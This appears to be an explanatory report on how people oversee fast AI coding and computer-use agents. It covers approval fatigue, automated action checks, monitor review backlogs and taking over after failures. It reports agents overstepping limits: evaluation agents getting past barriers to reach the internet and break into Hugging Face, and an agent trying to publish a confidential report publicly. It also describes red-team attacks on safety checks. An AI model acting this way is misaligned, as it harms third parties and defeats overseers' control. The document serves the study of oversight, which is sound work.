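The supervisor's loop has to keep pace with the agent's decisions separately at each layer of ECOM. The following times are invented, but they reflect the model's assumption that decisions at the upper layers come less often:

| Layer | Agent decides every | Supervisor needs | Keeps up now | Agent twice as fast | Agent four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
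| Tracking | 4 seconds | 40 seconds | No | No | No |
| Regulating | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Targeting | 4 hours | 30 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The supervisor loses the tracking loop first and the regulating loop next. In practice the upper layers degrade earlier than the table suggests, because they depend on observations from the layers below. Suppose an agent writes a progress summary at 10:00, changes its plan at 10:05 and receives the supervisor's correction to the summarized plan at 10:10. The supervisor had plenty of time to think, but the agent has already dropped the plan being corrected.

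At the targeting layer, the supervisor may hear about a choice only after the agent has built on it. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses a software component for a system's design, then writes code and tests that depend on it. Before the agent starts writing, the supervisor can reject the component with almost no rework. Afterwards, they have to decide whether a better component is worth redoing the work, and may accept the agent's choice even if they would never have made it themselves.

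### Clearer displays and the time to decide

Better displays can speed up the supervisor's loop, mainly by shortening the time spent on understanding. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which teams of coding agents turn recurring problems into enforced rules. The system also had interfaces through which a person could take part. In one, a "secretary" agent helped with delegated work, but the person still had to make sense of the team's tasks, reviews and rules. In a later version, the secretary summarised these, raised only the issues that needed attention and supplied the evidence on request.

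Four co-authors who had not helped design or build Relic or its interfaces tried both versions. They consistently found the later version easier to follow but still needed time to decide. While they deliberated, other agents kept working, and an agent with enough authority sometimes settled the question before the person answered. Du and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in how people and agents represent work is a separate problem from a mismatch in their speed.

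These walkthroughs are weak evidence because they involved four colleagues and no measurements, but simple arithmetic supports the conclusion. Suppose a supervisor spends 40 seconds on each review: 25 understanding the situation, 10 choosing and 5 acting. If a better display cut the 25 seconds to 5, the supervisor could review 20% of the commands instead of 10%. Instant understanding would raise the share to only 27%, and it would fall back to about 10% if the agent ran 2.7 times as fast.

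Faster understanding does not guarantee better decisions either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions a computer-use agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

### Oversight saturation

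With many agents, the problem shifts from one supervisor to a whole organisation's review process. Agents produce more work than people can check, and the amount grows with the number of agents. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation. Reviewers then trust the output too readily or approve requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills to judge the work. Saturation can go unnoticed for a long time, because careless review causes no visible trouble until a serious mistake gets through.

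Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. To find the limit, it could slip known failures into the queue and compare how many of them reviewers catch under normal pressure with how many they catch when they have ample time. Their framework draws on published research and advice from practitioners, and does not give a figure for a safe workload.

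Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, cite Anthropic's reports that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Automated filters choose which transcripts people see, so those 50 should be more worrying than a random sample, but the supervisors depend on the filters to choose well.

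Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring "time-to-review-and-patch" to show when review is falling behind. This is the sum of the delays from an agent's action to an automated flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. They illustrate it with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent reached an external chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person started reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that.

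The total is 168 minutes, and 89% of it came after a person had started the review. At 15 commands a minute, an agent could run 2,520 commands in that time. An instant flag would have reduced the total time by only 9%, so a better monitor would have helped far less than a quicker decision to stop the run.

A surge of flags could lengthen the delays. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the review would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could review faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough. They want governments to treat a lengthening delay as an alarm.

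A company could also make the measure look better by flagging fewer incidents, because unflagged incidents aren't counted in the average. Pistillo and colleagues partly address this with a companion measure, the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They report that companies have started to test their monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

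### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
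| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the runs |
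| 20 July | OpenAI finishes blocking new runs and informs Hugging Face |

The alert of 19 July came 11.5 days after the agents first accessed the internet. OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, so about 98% of the delay came before the alert. In the chatbot incident, most of the delay came after someone had begun to review the problem. A remedy that shortens one of these delays might therefore do little to shorten the other.

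Staff had already looked into related activity in June and decided against stopping the run, so noticing was not the only difficulty. OpenAI also reports that incident response leaders did not understand the significance of communication between the agents when they dealt with the alert of 5 July. In ECOM's terms, people had made relevant observations in the lower layers, but these did not lead anyone to reconsider at the targeting layer whether the evaluations should continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a quicker response.

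The agents produced more activity than anyone could have followed directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. That is roughly nine a minute. At 40 seconds each, one person would need about 19 working weeks to read them all. The investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

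The rate of the attack itself is less certain. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days, or 2.7 a minute. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports the same number over two and a half days, or 4.9 a minute. Both rates are averages across many agents and cover only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

### What each remedy restores

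The remedies restore different layers. Suppose an agent has a job of 150 commands, which takes 10 minutes without interruption. The following estimates use invented but plausible review times:

| Remedy | Time for the job | Layer restored to the supervisor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 40 seconds for approval of each command | 110 minutes | Tracking | The agent loses nearly all its speed |
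| Pause for a 4-minute review after every 75 commands | 18 minutes | Monitoring | Up to 74 commands may follow a mistake |
| Wait 2 minutes before each of three irreversible steps | 16 minutes | Targeting, at those steps | Someone has to identify the steps in advance |
| Let software check each command | About 10 minutes | None directly | The supervisor depends on the check |

Reichel and colleagues propose deliberate pacing, a less blunt remedy than slowing down every action. The agent can still work quickly, but it might pause before carrying out a consequential decision, or postpone later work until someone has reviewed the earlier results. Choosing when to pause is difficult. If the agent asks too early, the supervisor may not know enough to decide, and if it asks too late, a change of mind means redoing work.

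Nobody has yet tested whether deliberate pacing improves oversight. Reichel and colleagues based the proposal on 20 sources about slowing down software development, 12 of them from outside the academic literature. Most of these sources assume that developers write the code themselves and so have time to think while they write. Developers lose that time when an agent writes the code, which is a good reason to restore some of it, but also means the benefits described in the older sources may not carry over. The researchers plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before decisions and review afterwards.

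Pausing a whole team of agents delays more work than pausing one. Relic's interface lets a person pause the whole team, and Du and colleagues consider this a practical way to stop the situation from changing while the person thinks. But if every important decision requires a pause, the agents spend much of their time waiting for one person.

Batching works well when the supervisor can undo the whole batch. Reading one combined change is usually quicker than reading 75 separate commands, and it shows whether the work is heading in the right direction. But if the agent continues during the 4-minute review, it can run another 60 commands that build on a mistake.

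Stopping points before irreversible steps use the supervisor's time more efficiently. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person has no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or step in after the consequential change. It therefore recommends setting checkpoints according to risk, with perhaps none for steps that only read data. The agent can continue with reversible work while it waits for the supervisor. Du and colleagues also mention deadlines, after which another authorised member of the team may proceed. A deadline keeps work moving, but if that member is an agent, it can make the decision whenever the supervisor responds too late.

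Automated action checks can keep up with the tracking layer while people set the rules and review the exceptions. Pistillo and colleagues point out that such checks generally block single actions, so an agent can keep trying to get around them at full speed. Suspending the agent after several blocks would stop these attempts but would also interrupt harmless work more often. The supervisor still doesn't regain control at the tracking layer and has to rely on the checks' reports to learn what the agent attempted.

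### Is speed itself the fault?

Fast lower loops are normal in ECOM. A car's stability control, for example, shouldn't have to wait for the driver's permission. A suitable limit can keep an agent's speed from increasing the damage it can do. Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong records, one every four seconds, and its supervisor takes four minutes to stop it. It deletes 60 records, and an agent ten times as fast deletes 600. If software allows at most 20 deletions, both agents delete 20.

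This argument depends on someone having chosen the right limit. That is harder with an AI agent than with stability control, which does not change the driver's route. An agent can revise its plan as quickly as it acts, so the supervisor may have set limits for a situation that no longer exists.

The Hugging Face intrusion supports both sides. Slowing the agents would not have been enough, because even at a tenth of their speed they could have done more than a full-speed day's work in the 11.5 days before the alert. A working barrier between the agents and the internet would have prevented the intrusion at any speed. But OpenAI had put barriers in place, and the agents got past them. After that, the damage depended on how fast the agents worked and how long people took to stop them.

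## Efficiency, thoroughness and the approval of agent actions

A supervisor who approves an agent's commands one at a time has to decide how carefully to read each one. Careful reading takes time away from other work, while a quick glance may let a dangerous command through. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Hollnagel calls this kind of choice the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO).

### Why people cannot avoid the trade-off

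Hollnagel (2013), in slides also titled *The ETTO Principle*, describes a trade-off between the resources people spend preparing an activity and those they spend doing it. Too much preparation may leave too little time to act, and too little preparation may lead to a wrong action. Nobody can maximise both at once, and an activity needs a minimum of each to succeed.

One of his examples comes from air traffic control at Frankfurt. A clearance takes about 4.7 seconds in the standard wording and 3.0 seconds in the shorter wording that controllers use. With 50 arrivals an hour and 14 transmissions for each, there are 700 transmissions an hour. If all of them were like this one, they would take 55 minutes in the standard wording and 35 in the shorter wording, not counting the time pilots take to read instructions back. Controllers who always used the standard wording could hardly handle the traffic.

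People also make the trade-off when they have enough time. In *Resilience Engineering*, Baxter gives other reasons for it, including a preference for less effort, a wish to keep some time in reserve, pressure from colleagues, and organisations that officially put safety first but prioritise deadlines in practice.

The trade-off usually takes the form of a working rule. Hounsgaard (2018), in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, lists 17 of them. The right column of this table applies five to permission prompts:

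| Working rule | How a supervisor might apply it |
|---|---|
| It looks fine | Approve a command that resembles the last ten |
| It is normally OK, so there is no need to check | Approve because nothing has gone wrong this month |
| Someone checked it earlier | Approve because the command belongs to an approved plan |
| Someone will check it later | Approve because a colleague will review the code |
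| I am not an expert, so you decide | Approve a command that the supervisor cannot read |

Such rules usually work, which is why people keep using them. Hollnagel retells a case from 1931 in which a saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He had done this about 20 times a day for three months, or over 1,500 times, without injury. The shortcut that caused the accident had also made him faster on all those occasions, so an investigator who looked only at the accident would miss why he took it.

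Shortcuts that are each reasonable can also combine to let a problem go unnoticed. Hounsgaard describes family doctors who read only the heading of a scan result, to save time for other patients. They expected the heading to mention every important finding, but the hospital's agreed procedure was to include only the main one. Doctors at the spine centre normally didn't look at the scan at all, partly because the hospital and the family doctor had already checked it. An unexpected finding could get past all three. In the same way, a coding agent's supervisor and a colleague who reviews the code could each rely on the other, and on an automated check, to catch problems.

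### Does ETTO only explain things afterwards?

After an accident, an analyst can always say that someone was too efficient or, if help came too late, too thorough. Because the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off principle can be made to fit every outcome, it can't be used to predict any of them. Hollnagel acknowledges the role of hindsight, noting that people are expected to have been thorough "when with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient". This explains why blame is often unfair, but it doesn't make the principle testable.

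Hounsgaard replies that the working rules helped her predict where people's performance would vary while a workflow was still being designed. Her slides do not show how often those predictions were correct. Cooper (2022) argues more broadly in *The Emperor has no clothes* that there is no peer-reviewed evidence that the school of safety research to which Hollnagel belongs has any effect on health and safety at work.

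ETTO makes predictions if the analyst specifies in advance how much effort checking takes and how serious a mistake would be. It implies that supervisors will read prompts less carefully when there are more of them or when each takes longer to understand, and more carefully when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Simple habituation would also explain a decline in care over many prompts, but it gives no reason to expect more care when the stakes rise. An experiment that varied the stakes could distinguish the two explanations.

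### What careful approval costs

Suppose a supervisor answers 240 permission prompts a day, and one in 1,200 is for a dangerous command. A dangerous command then turns up about once in five working days, or 50 times in a year of 250 days. Reading a prompt carefully takes 40 seconds and glancing at it takes 3:

| | Careful reading | Glancing |
|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 160 minutes | 12 minutes |
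| Dangerous commands missed per year | 0 at best | 43 |

The figure of 43 is based on a catch rate of 13.6%, measured in an Anthropic experiment described below. Careful reading takes an extra 148 minutes a day, or about 617 hours a year. That is over 14 hours for each additional dangerous command stopped, so careful reading saves time only if such a command would do more than 14 hours' damage on average. Deleting a live database would probably do that much damage, unlike deleting a scratch folder.

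Careful review takes the supervisor extra time every day, although a dangerous command appears on only one day in five. Surfing Complexity's *Caveat promptor* (2025), a blog post that applies ETTO to coding agents, predicts that reminders to review more carefully will therefore not improve reliability. A reminder leaves the workload and the pressure to finish unchanged.

### How often people say no

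*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. It attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 97%.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. In the example above, a supervisor who read every word and refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts. Stronger evidence is that many users have turned off at least some prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

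Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of single actions. This fits the idea that people engage more at the monitoring layer than at the tracking layer. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to improve it, because users who choose to keep planning can tell Claude what to change. The 39% rate therefore shows that people use plan approval to steer the work, but they might still miss a dangerous step in a plan.

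### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also measured how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated action check.

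The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person behind the check would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, if that person had been no more attentive than the testers. Someone who saw far fewer prompts might be more attentive.

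The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the decline, but not why people missed about 83% at the start. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the beginning.

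Supervisors would probably do better on their own projects. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose and were less likely to recognise a command that did not belong. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that did well. Still, to match the check, supervisors would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did, and familiarity alone seems unlikely to achieve that.

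Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands blocked by mistake, which is a larger gap in the results. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. If one in 1,200 commands is dangerous, a check that wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 13 wrong blocks for every right one.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

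These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show which mode causes more harm overall. For example, if the safety systems had flagged a hypothetical 1% of manual sessions and 4% of auto sessions, the order would reverse, with 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 9.6 in auto mode. People may also choose different modes for different work.

Outside testers tried to defeat the check. After Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks and Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation, Trajectory Labs hid hostile instructions in material that agents would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence that the check works, because even without additional safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude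 models. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average.

### What an automated action check takes over

In auto mode, fixed permission rules apply first, although the software sets aside rules so broad that they would let nearly any command skip the check. A second model then reviews most of the remaining actions. It looks for those that are destructive or irreversible, or that go beyond the user's request. If it blocks one, the agent receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer route. In ECOM's terms, the check takes over a fast loop and leaves the slower ones to the supervisor and the agent:

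| Layer | What the check does | What remains for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Allows or blocks actions | Answer the prompts that explicit rules still require, and approve actions again after repeated blocks |
| Regulating | Blocks actions outside set limits | Write the limits in advance |
| Monitoring | Nothing directly | Approve plans, read results and deal with exceptions |
| Targeting | Compares actions with the request | Set the goal and decide whether it is still right |

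In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The user no longer had to watch every upload but still handled the exception, deciding where a confidential report could go.

The supervisor's task becomes harder when repeated blocks trigger a return to manual approval. They must then start judging commands in the middle of a job, when they may not have followed the earlier steps and their skills may have faded.

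The check makes its own trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, which Baxter notes machines do only if someone has built it in. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor built it into theirs. Their check uses a small model because it has to answer before each reviewed action runs, and it is more lenient when less is at stake. It can also open files, so it can read what a script does, whereas a person who sees the command to run the script usually sees only its name.

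Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak do not say how many of the blocked actions were harmless. An automated check does not tire, but it can be inconsistent. When they repeated cases to test for this, some verdicts varied, usually because the instructions were too vague.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Such questions often concern the goal, so a supervisor who turns on auto mode to avoid prompts at the tracking layer may also receive fewer questions at the targeting layer.

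In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since done the same for Claude Code's other plans, and on 22 October it announced that most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team would follow a week later. Sessions under Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode, as do runs that a script starts without a person present. In these scripted runs, the software refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program grants it. Cursor has also made its own check the default for new users.

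### Can a better display rescue approval?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied whether people catch an agent's mistakes when they have more information than a single command. They ran three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, with 12 employees of a large technology firm in each.

In the first study, participants supervised several jobs at once, such as working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that job gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a youth ticket because it could not find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

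The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The list took the longest to use. Each display was used with different tasks, which may account for part of the difference.

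The third study built the list into a fuller interface and compared it with the original display. Each participant judged four answers with each, two of them wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these averages:

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

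The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers. With 12 participants, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected, and the gain in speed is also uncertain. Still, a display that increases people's confidence in wrong answers could make oversight worse.

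### Replace approval or redesign it?

Some developers and researchers regard approving individual actions as a ritual. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards for an agent, one that prompts a person five times and another that prompts them hundreds of times. The reviewer in the second case may be too tired to notice the one request that matters, even though that safeguard seems safer. If attention is limited, each unnecessary prompt leaves less of it for a dangerous command. On this view, software should make the routine decisions, as Anthropic and Cursor have arranged.

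The other position is that approval fails because most prompts are badly designed. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), file edits and plans often come with a useful preview, but the most common prompts show only a command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to their files. Some cases involved both.

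Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants' approval decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. A bare command reveals little of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing users what an action will affect and whether it can be undone, and letting them reject a whole approach as well as a single action. It also recommends that software not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

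During the clean-up in the payments repair, a supervisor may approve a deletion command with the argument "all", but probably won't if the request says that it will permanently delete 3,012 records, 3,000 of them belonging to other teams. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a further option in Amazon's agent software, which lets a person change the details of a proposed action. The supervisor could then replace "all" with "payments" and let the agent continue.

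The tester experiment fits this position. People caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, when they should have caught most of them if fatigue were the whole problem. Showing people fewer prompts would probably not be enough on its own.

But redesign has also had disappointing results. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. These rules stopped fewer unrequested actions than either approval of each action or automated review, and people explicitly approved most of the unrequested actions that went through. Together with the browser studies, this suggests that neither more information nor more control guarantees better decisions.

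The two positions conflict less if they apply to different actions. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Hollnagel likewise suggests insisting on thoroughness at transitions known to be critical, rather than everywhere, which would cripple the work. A supervisor who spends 12 minutes a day glancing at 240 prompts could instead spend four minutes on each of three irreversible actions, with their consequences spelled out.

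No one has tested whether people would catch more in those four minutes. An experiment could plant the same dangerous commands among many or few prompts, and show people either the bare command or its consequences. The arrangement also depends on software to choose the right three actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and a supervisor who saw only the blocked commands would have missed those 116.

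## Taking back control after an agent fails mid-task

When a damaging command gets past both the supervisor and the automated check, someone has to stop the agent and put the work right. In a takeover, a person resumes work that automation was doing. People who have been working in the lower layers all along already know the current state of the work and what they were about to do next. Someone taking over has to learn the state and recover the plan, often while the process keeps changing. This makes evaluating the situation take longer, so COCOM's time condition is harder to meet. Someone who is out of practice may also need longer to choose and act.

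### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators with the rest. The more advanced the system was, the more its safety could depend on a person who rarely practised controlling it.

Practised operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing back and forth. Because physical skills fade without use, an operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. If the readings then swing, the operator must work out whether the plant is faulty or their correction was wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has usually gone wrong already.

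Operators also need a mental picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. This picture consisted of predictions and decisions they could use later, so a screen of current readings could not replace it. An operator who has to act immediately has only minimal information to work with.

Automation can make a fault more dangerous by hiding it until the automation can no longer compensate. In January 1997, ice built up on the wings of a Comair commuter aircraft, and a routine left turn became steeper than the autopilot had commanded. The autopilot steered right to correct it, but gave no warning when the bank passed 25 degrees, the most it could command, and disconnected at 45 degrees. The pilots responded within a second, but the aircraft rolled almost upside down in less than two seconds.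 All 29 people on board died. A coding agent can similarly hide a fault if it keeps working around a failing service and reports the problem only when it runs out of alternatives.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and ran no experiment of her own. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of her argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They gave people a navigation task with an expert system to help, varied how much control people kept, and then made the expert system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. People who kept more control lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to a shift from actively working on the task to passively receiving information. A practised skill is unlikely to fade much during one experiment, so people can evidently be slow to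 take over even when their skills are intact.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from automation when there was no emergency. Before each request, the drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower and more variable when they had been reading. At the simulated 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of these times and 800 metres in the longest.

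Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average of the 520 mean takeover times was 2.72 seconds, and the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within studies showed what changed them:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
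| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Receiving a takeover request | 0.58 seconds shorter |

Drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a slow takeover can be careful. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time instead of aiming for the fastest response. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) adds that a lead time based on emergencies, such as seven seconds, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in ordinary handovers.

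The average of 2.72 seconds probably makes takeovers look easier than they are. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and practice made them faster. The averages also excluded drivers who never responded. Of the 520 means, 486 came from conditions in which the car prompted the driver to take over. An agent that deletes the wrong records usually gives no such prompt, because it has not detected the error.

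These times do not apply to coding. A driver can see the road at once, while a supervisor may have to read hundreds of lines to find out what an agent has done. Bainbridge's 15 to 30 minutes is probably a better guide for a long job.

### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

Takeover time usually ends when the driver first steers or brakes. Some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed counted a takeover as soon as the driver turned the wheel two degrees, which does not show that the car was under control.

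Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how drivers regained control after automation switched off, using data from 37 experienced drivers in a simulator. In one drive, the automation switched off after six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. A car at 70 miles an hour travels over a kilometre in that time. After the first ten seconds or so, drivers steered more steadily if the switch-off had come at a fixed time. This may be because they expected it, but they were also less likely to be distracted at that moment.

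Watching the road does not guarantee a good takeover either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), reliable automation drove people behind another car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. They had seen it without understanding that they needed to act. A supervisor who watches an agent's commands scroll past could make the same mistake.

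### Air France 447

Air France 447 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. While the captain was resting, two co-pilots were flying the Airbus A330 at 35,000 feet. Ice blocked the tubes that measured its speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight recorders captured the next few seconds:

| Time after the disconnection warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | One pilot says he has the controls |
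| 2 to 3 seconds | He pulls the stick most of the way back, and the aircraft starts to climb steeply |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning begins |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |

This takeover was fast by the standard of the driving studies, but the aircraft kept climbing until it stalled, and the pilot at the controls continued to raise the nose as it fell. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the warning, killing everyone on board.

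In ECOM's terms, the autopilot handed the tracking layer to the crew without the information they needed at the layers above. The fault display did not show that the speed sensors had frozen. It showed a maximum speed, which the pilots could have misread as a warning that they were flying too fast. Pilots can fly without a valid speed reading if they hold a suitable nose angle and thrust, and choosing these values is part of the regulating layer. The crew never settled on them, so the pilot moved the stick without a sound target.

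The crew were monitoring the flight before the handover. A few minutes earlier they had discussed the turbulence ahead, then changed heading, slowed down and switched on the engine de-icing. Their understanding of the situation did not include the fault that suddenly mattered, but they recognised the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds. They did not get from that observation to a workable plan, and practice at that step might have helped more than closer attention to the instruments.

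### Taking over a half-finished coding task

Suppose the supervisor of the payments repair asks an agent to fix the live service. The agent has to correct the refund code, fill in the missing totals for 8,000 payments and email 200 customers who received too much money. Partway through, the supervisor notices that it has been counting cancelled refunds as if the shop had paid them. By then the agent has changed six files, filled in 5,000 totals and sent 120 emails. The supervisor could take over as follows:

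1. **Stop.** The supervisor stops the agent and anything it started, including subagents and a scheduled job that sends the emails. As the live service may now be using wrong totals, the supervisor also suspends refunds.
2. **List what changed.** Inside the repository, the project folder whose history a version control system records, a comparison with the last saved version shows the six files. Outside it, the supervisor checks the agent's log against the database and the email service's list of sent messages.
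3. **Decide whether to roll back or continue.** The answer may differ for the code, the database and the emails.
4. **Rebuild the plan.** The supervisor writes down the goal, the cause of the failure, what is finished and what remains.
5. **Resume.** The supervisor recalculates ten totals, checks them by hand and only then corrects the others.

Bainbridge distinguished processes that operators can shut down with little loss from those that they must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Code on a laptop can be left overnight, so a programmer taking over often has far more time than a pilot. A live shop is more like the aircraft, because customers keep paying while the supervisor investigates. Suspending refunds stabilises the part that is doing damage and gives the supervisor time to think.

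For the third step, rolling back saves time if

time to restore + time to redo good work < time to check and repair

Suppose restoring the old code takes 1 minute and redoing the useful edits takes 15, while checking and repairing the agent's version takes 40. The supervisor should roll back the code. But restoring the morning's database backup would also erase 340 payments customers have made since, so the supervisor should instead recalculate the totals from the individual refund records, which still exist. Nobody can unsend the emails, so the supervisor has to identify the customers who received a false claim and write to them again.

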